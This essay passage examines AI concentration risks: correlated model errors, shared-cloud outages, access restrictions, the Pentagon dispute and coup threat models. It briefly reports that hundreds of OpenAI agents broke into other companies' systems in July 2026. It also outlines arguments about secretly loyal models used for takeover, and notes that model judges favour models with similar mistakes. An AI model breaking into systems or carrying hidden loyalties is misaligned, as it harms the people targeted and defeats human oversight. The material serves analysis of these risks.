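All the outside developers within six months of the leader in September were Chinese, so the length of any pause depends largely on Amodei's third step. Talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments have not come close to it. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline.

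Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

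A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, and it would give each government some practice in believing the other's reports. It wouldn't slow anyone's training. Neither government yet has a way to check what the other's developers are doing, and Amodei's plan makes such checks a condition of any global agreement. Embedded evaluators could in principle carry out these checks if Chinese companies accepted them.

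## Single points of failure

A few developers can reach agreements more easily than many can, but each then supplies a larger share of the AI people use. A dominant developer can become a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. A fault in its model causes the same mistake wherever people use it. Customers can lose access if its servers break down or somebody decides to cut them off. The few people who control the developer could also use it to gain power over everyone else.

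Whether having more developers would solve these problems depends on how often separate developers fail for the same reason.

### How shared causes defeat backups

Suppose a hospital can switch between three AI providers, and each is out of service 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose half of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that hits all three, such as a fault at a cloud company they all rent from. All three are then down together at least 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

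The table gives the time per year when every provider is down.

| Providers | No common causes | 1% of failures have a common cause | Half of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 104 minutes | 44 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 44 hours |
| 10 | Effectively none | 53 minutes | 44 hours |

If each provider fails a fraction *p* of the time and a share *β* of those failures hits all of them, they all fail together at least *βp* of the time, however many there are. If half the failures are shared and the rest are independent, adding a second provider cuts a hospital's downtime by about half, and adding eight more reduces it very little further. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers, since a second model catches the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too.

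### Why customers choose the same model

People have long compared reliance on one algorithm to planting one crop, which does well until a disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. A firm that used its own staff would have an independent ranking. If that ranking were as accurate as the algorithm's and had a different first choice, that candidate would, on average,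 be better than the algorithm's second choice.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent.

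| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own staff** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They end up with 6.18 each, slightly less than the 6.21 they would get if both kept their own staff. Each firm ignores the harm it does to the other by removing an independent opinion.

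The loss in this example is only half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough to put the best candidate first about 61 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem "to pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. The everyday loss from sharing a model may therefore be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan's lasting point is that each customer picks the best model available and has no reason to choose a different one for the sake of variety that mostly benefits others.

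### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Customers who use several models usually assume that models from different companies fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two sets of multiple-choice answers. One came from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford test suite. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

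When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random guesses would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

Accuracy mattered much more than coming from the same company, which raised the match rate by only about two percentage points on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies match 60 per cent of the time if both are of average accuracy and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation better than average. A Google model and one from the start-up Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

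Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms rank applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) get no interview. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any good ranking would reject, so not all of the 20 per cent were treated unfairly.

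Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to all the options. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 65 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.42. Zero means that they are as independent as their accuracies allow.

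Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker that shares the other model's blind spots will miss the errors they cause. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that, after allowing for accuracy, every marker gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on questions with known answers.

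### The trouble with measuring independence

Two models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that neither model misses any of the easy half of a test and that each misses 40 per cent of the hard half at random. Each model then fails 20 per cent of the whole test, and both fail on the same 8 per cent. That is twice the 4 per cent given by multiplying their failure rates, although neither model has influenced the other.

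Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline, using a method psychologists developed for exams. Most of the apparent correlation on Helm disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But the method can also hide a real monoculture. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, it treated the shared mistakes as a result of hard questions, because the data included no other models that did well on those questions. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether Helm's models are independent or the whole collection is too uniform to reveal a monoculture.

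The hospital's two models fail together 8 per cent of the time, not 4 per cent, whatever the explanation. But the explanation matters a great deal for the remedy. If the cause is hard questions, a model of the same ability from another developer will not help, however differently it is trained. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason better models resemble one another.

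Newer work supports the view that counting companies is a poor test of independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten sets of questions. They estimated how differently two models work by compressing the models' answers to unrelated prompts, as one would compress a computer file, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. They then removed the part of the result that came only from the length of the answers and the characters in them.

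Pairs of models that looked more different on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of questions, though the effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. When panels of five models decided by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels chosen at random. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the 20 providers' models differ so little, which they suspect is due to similar training data and methods, and perhaps distillation.

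Software shows the same pattern. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of a critical program and let the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions still tended to fail on the same inputs, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents using 23 models and also found many shared failures.

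In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, then measured how much voting among the programs helped. A single program passed all its tests 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five raised that to 91 per cent. That was only 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 95 per cent. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain, so using different models helped, though their failures were still not independent.

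Using many copies of one model helps least. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.68 on average. A standard formula converts *N* correlated forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand copies would be worth fewer than 1.5.

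Tieman and Markou recount that when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, hundreds took part and few refused. If the agents are copies that share the disposition that caused the break-ins, one cautious agent can't be expected to stop the rest.

### Outages

Shared causes are easier to see in outages, because companies publish the times.

| Date | What failed | How long | What it affected |
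|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Claude, after an error at a supplier | 2½ hours | Claude's website, coding tool and service for programmers |
| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia | 14½ hours | Slack, Atlassian, Snapchat and many others |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude | Nearly 3 hours | Claude's website, coding and office agents, and service for programmers |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | Grok's website and apps, its service for programmers, and Grok on X |
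| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 34 minutes, then a second disruption | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |

In the first incident, an error at an unnamed supplier exposed a weakness in Anthropic's own systems, and that weakness also slowed the recovery, according to the company's report, *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*.

The Amazon failure began with a single database service, DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when automatic processes run in a certain order. It struck the system that keeps DynamoDB's internet addresses up to date, so other services, including Amazon's own tools for starting new servers, could no longer find the database. Amazon restored DynamoDB in under three hours, but a separate component that distributes traffic between servers then had problems for most of the next day, according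 to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the whole disruption at more than 15 hours. A customer that had bought its software from several companies could have lost all of it at once if those companies all relied on Amazon.

The overlapping outages of September 2026 are harder to interpret. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's began at 14:43. Some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google never confirmed it.

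SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic attributed its own outage to an infrastructure problem and did not name a supplier. OpenAI blamed a routing error, though ITPro reports that some users suggested people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. No company has linked the incidents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

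Whether coincidence is a plausible explanation depends on what counts as an outage. If each of the three is down 1 per cent of the time, independent failures would overlap for about 32 seconds a year, and the 34-minute overlap on 3 September would be about 65 years' worth. But these failures affected only some users and some requests. If each company has partial failures 5 per cent of the time, they would overlap by chance for about an hour a year. A common cause is quite likely for Claude and Grok, given the Memphis lease and the seven minutes between their failures. The evidence for a link to OpenAI is much weaker.

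When some providers fail, their users can overload the rest by switching to them. If three equal providers each run at 60 per cent of capacity and two fail, the third faces demand equal to 180 per cent of its capacity. To survive the loss of one provider, three equal providers must each keep a third of their capacity idle, whereas ten need to keep only a tenth idle. A larger field therefore needs less spare capacity, which is an important advantage while computing power is scarce.

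The advantage disappears if the providers share a data centre. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Infrastructure is also what developers most often rent from the same few companies.

### Access withdrawn by choice

A developer's refusal to serve a customer may last much longer than an outage. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it selected, which could use the model to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

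The decision gave one company a say in who could use the best tool available to defend themselves. A hospital outside the programme had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Even then, the new model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. There was a good reason for the restriction, because a general release would have given attackers the same tool. Each additional frontier developer makes customers less dependent on Anthropic's judgement but also makes Anthropic's caution less effective.

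In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it was the government that cut off a supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it shut a company out of defence contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

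The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

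That argument also applies to developers other than Anthropic. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, and a developer that hands over the weights has still chosen how to train them. A government that takes the risk seriously would need several suppliers, or copies of models that it can run itself.

The number of developers also affected each side's bargaining power. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies could sell it capable models. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its conditions would have been much harder to refuse. Competition therefore weakened those conditions, which is a drawback for people who welcome them and a safeguard for people who think elected governments should set military policy.

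### Control in a few hands

A developer large enough to be indispensable could also influence the government meant to regulate it. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to shape regulation and file sweeping patents.

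Concentration makes lobbying easier to organise. Suppose a rule would be worth $1 billion to the industry. A developer with half the market gains $500 million and will lobby for it on its own. If 100 equal companies share the market, each gains $10 million and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Vipra and Korinek argue that a government can watch a few companies more easily, but a few companies can also build influence with the government more easily. The Pentagon dispute shows that a leading developer can still lose badly, and the leaders do not always want the same rules.

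A more extreme fear is that a small group could use AI to seize the state. Coups have always needed many people, because someone has to occupy the buildings and obey the orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or group, and the loyalty would spread to every system built from that model.
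- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, for planning, persuasion or hacking.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a description of secretly loyal AI as behaving "like a human spy". Such an AI would appear to respect the law while working for its hidden master.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't mistreat its security forces, or the population they come from, beyond a certain point, because those forces may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Replacing soldiers and police officers with machines would remove that restraint. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the danger could start inside a company, when an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to an unreleased model and, with nobody else in the company overseeing them, begin to use it for their own purposes.

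No one has attempted such a coup, so these are arguments about what sufficiently capable AI would allow. The weakest step in the argument is probably replacing soldiers, which would take years of visible purchases that legislators and officers could resist. Exclusive access is much closer to present practice, since leading developers already have models stronger than the ones they sell.

States have traditionally guarded against coups by dividing their armed forces, so that no commander can win alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this idea to computing. Dividing computing power among several organisations protects a government only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control.

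Suppose a government keeps three models from three developers for emergencies. Models A and B run on cloud X, and model C runs on cloud Y. At least two organisations would have to collude to disable all three, such as cloud X's provider and either cloud Y's provider or C's developer. If the government moves C to cloud X to save money, that cloud's provider alone can disable all three. Because the number of developers is the same in both cases, a better measure of safety is the smallest number of organisations that could together disable every model.

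### One national project

Some people want to concentrate control deliberately. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people at most tasks. A single national project would end racing between American companies and could pause without an antitrust exemption. The government could vet its staff, guard its buildings and keep its computers off the internet. The project would also answer, at least in principle, to elected officials and courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners.

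The case against it depends on how many organisations have to fail before something terrible happens. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance, in a given period, of being compromised by thieves or by people who plant a hidden loyalty.

| Equal developers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that more than half are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
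| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |

A thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one careless developer, so the middle column applies, and it favours a single project. With three developers, the chance of a theft is 14 per cent. A single project could be nearly three times as vulnerable to theft as each of them and still do no worse. The last column applies to conspirators who need to control most of a country's AI. To match three developers there, a single project would have to cut its risk from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, making it seven times harder to subvert than an ordinary developer.

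The security advantage is also less certain than the table implies. A project that merged three companies' staff would give access to as many people as the three companies did separately, and it would attract more attention from foreign intelligence services. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked on the Manhattan Project. Even without theft, the project's lead would last only a few months if open-weight developers keep catching up at their present speed.

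Better governance is the strongest reply to the fear of a takeover. Congress could require several officials to approve any use of the most capable models, admit outside evaluators, and give courts and legislators their own access. Several allied countries could share control. But these rules would have to bind the president, who would probably direct the project, and they would matter most when a president wanted to break them. In the Pentagon dispute, a private supplier could object to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and sue the government. A national project would have no independent supplier to do either.

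### What more developers would add

Another developer is a useful backup only in the respects in which it differs from the one it replaces.

| What the backup has of its own | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cloud and data centre | An outage at the main provider's cloud | Mistakes that both models make |
| Different training data and methods | Shared mistakes | Outages, if both models run on one cloud |
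| Weights on the customer's own servers | A developer or government withdrawing access | Flaws already in the model, which also goes out of date |
| An owner in another country | An order from the customer's main supplier's government | An order from the backup's own government |

Few developers are fully independent of each other. Most rely on Nvidia's chips and a few cloud providers, and train their models on the same public web. Some have trained models on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation, or started from another company's weights. If a flaw in one widely used open model passes into fifty adaptations, all fifty share a single point of failure, even though a leaderboard lists them separately. Separate ownership can still help, because if one company withdraws its service, the other forty-nine can remain available.

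The formula for correlated forecasters gives a rough limit on the benefit of having more developers. If the errors of different developers' models have a correlation of 0.5, ten developers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of developers is equivalent to more than two. If the correlation falls to 0.2, ten are equivalent to 3.6. Making developers less alike would help more than adding another dozen that use the same methods.

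Each extra developer also adds risk, because someone could steal its model or its customers could misuse it. Newer developers tend to have lower safety scores than the leaders, so their models may well be more likely than average to be stolen. A newcomer adds these risks even if it is a poor backup. For example, one that imitates the leading model and runs in the same data centre adds nearly as much risk of theft as any other, but very little protection against shared failure.

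Because customers choose models one at a time, the market is unlikely to produce enough variety by itself. Financial regulators already address a version of this problem. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to assess their dependence on technology suppliers and plan how to leave a critical one. A similar rule could require hospitals or power companies to have a second model with a different cloud and a different ancestry, and to test switching to it every year. A few existing developers already differ enough for this to be useful without new ones, but developers would have to disclose which models, data and data centres they rely on. Customers could not tell from the companies' statements about 3 September whether Claude and Grok had failed for the same reason.
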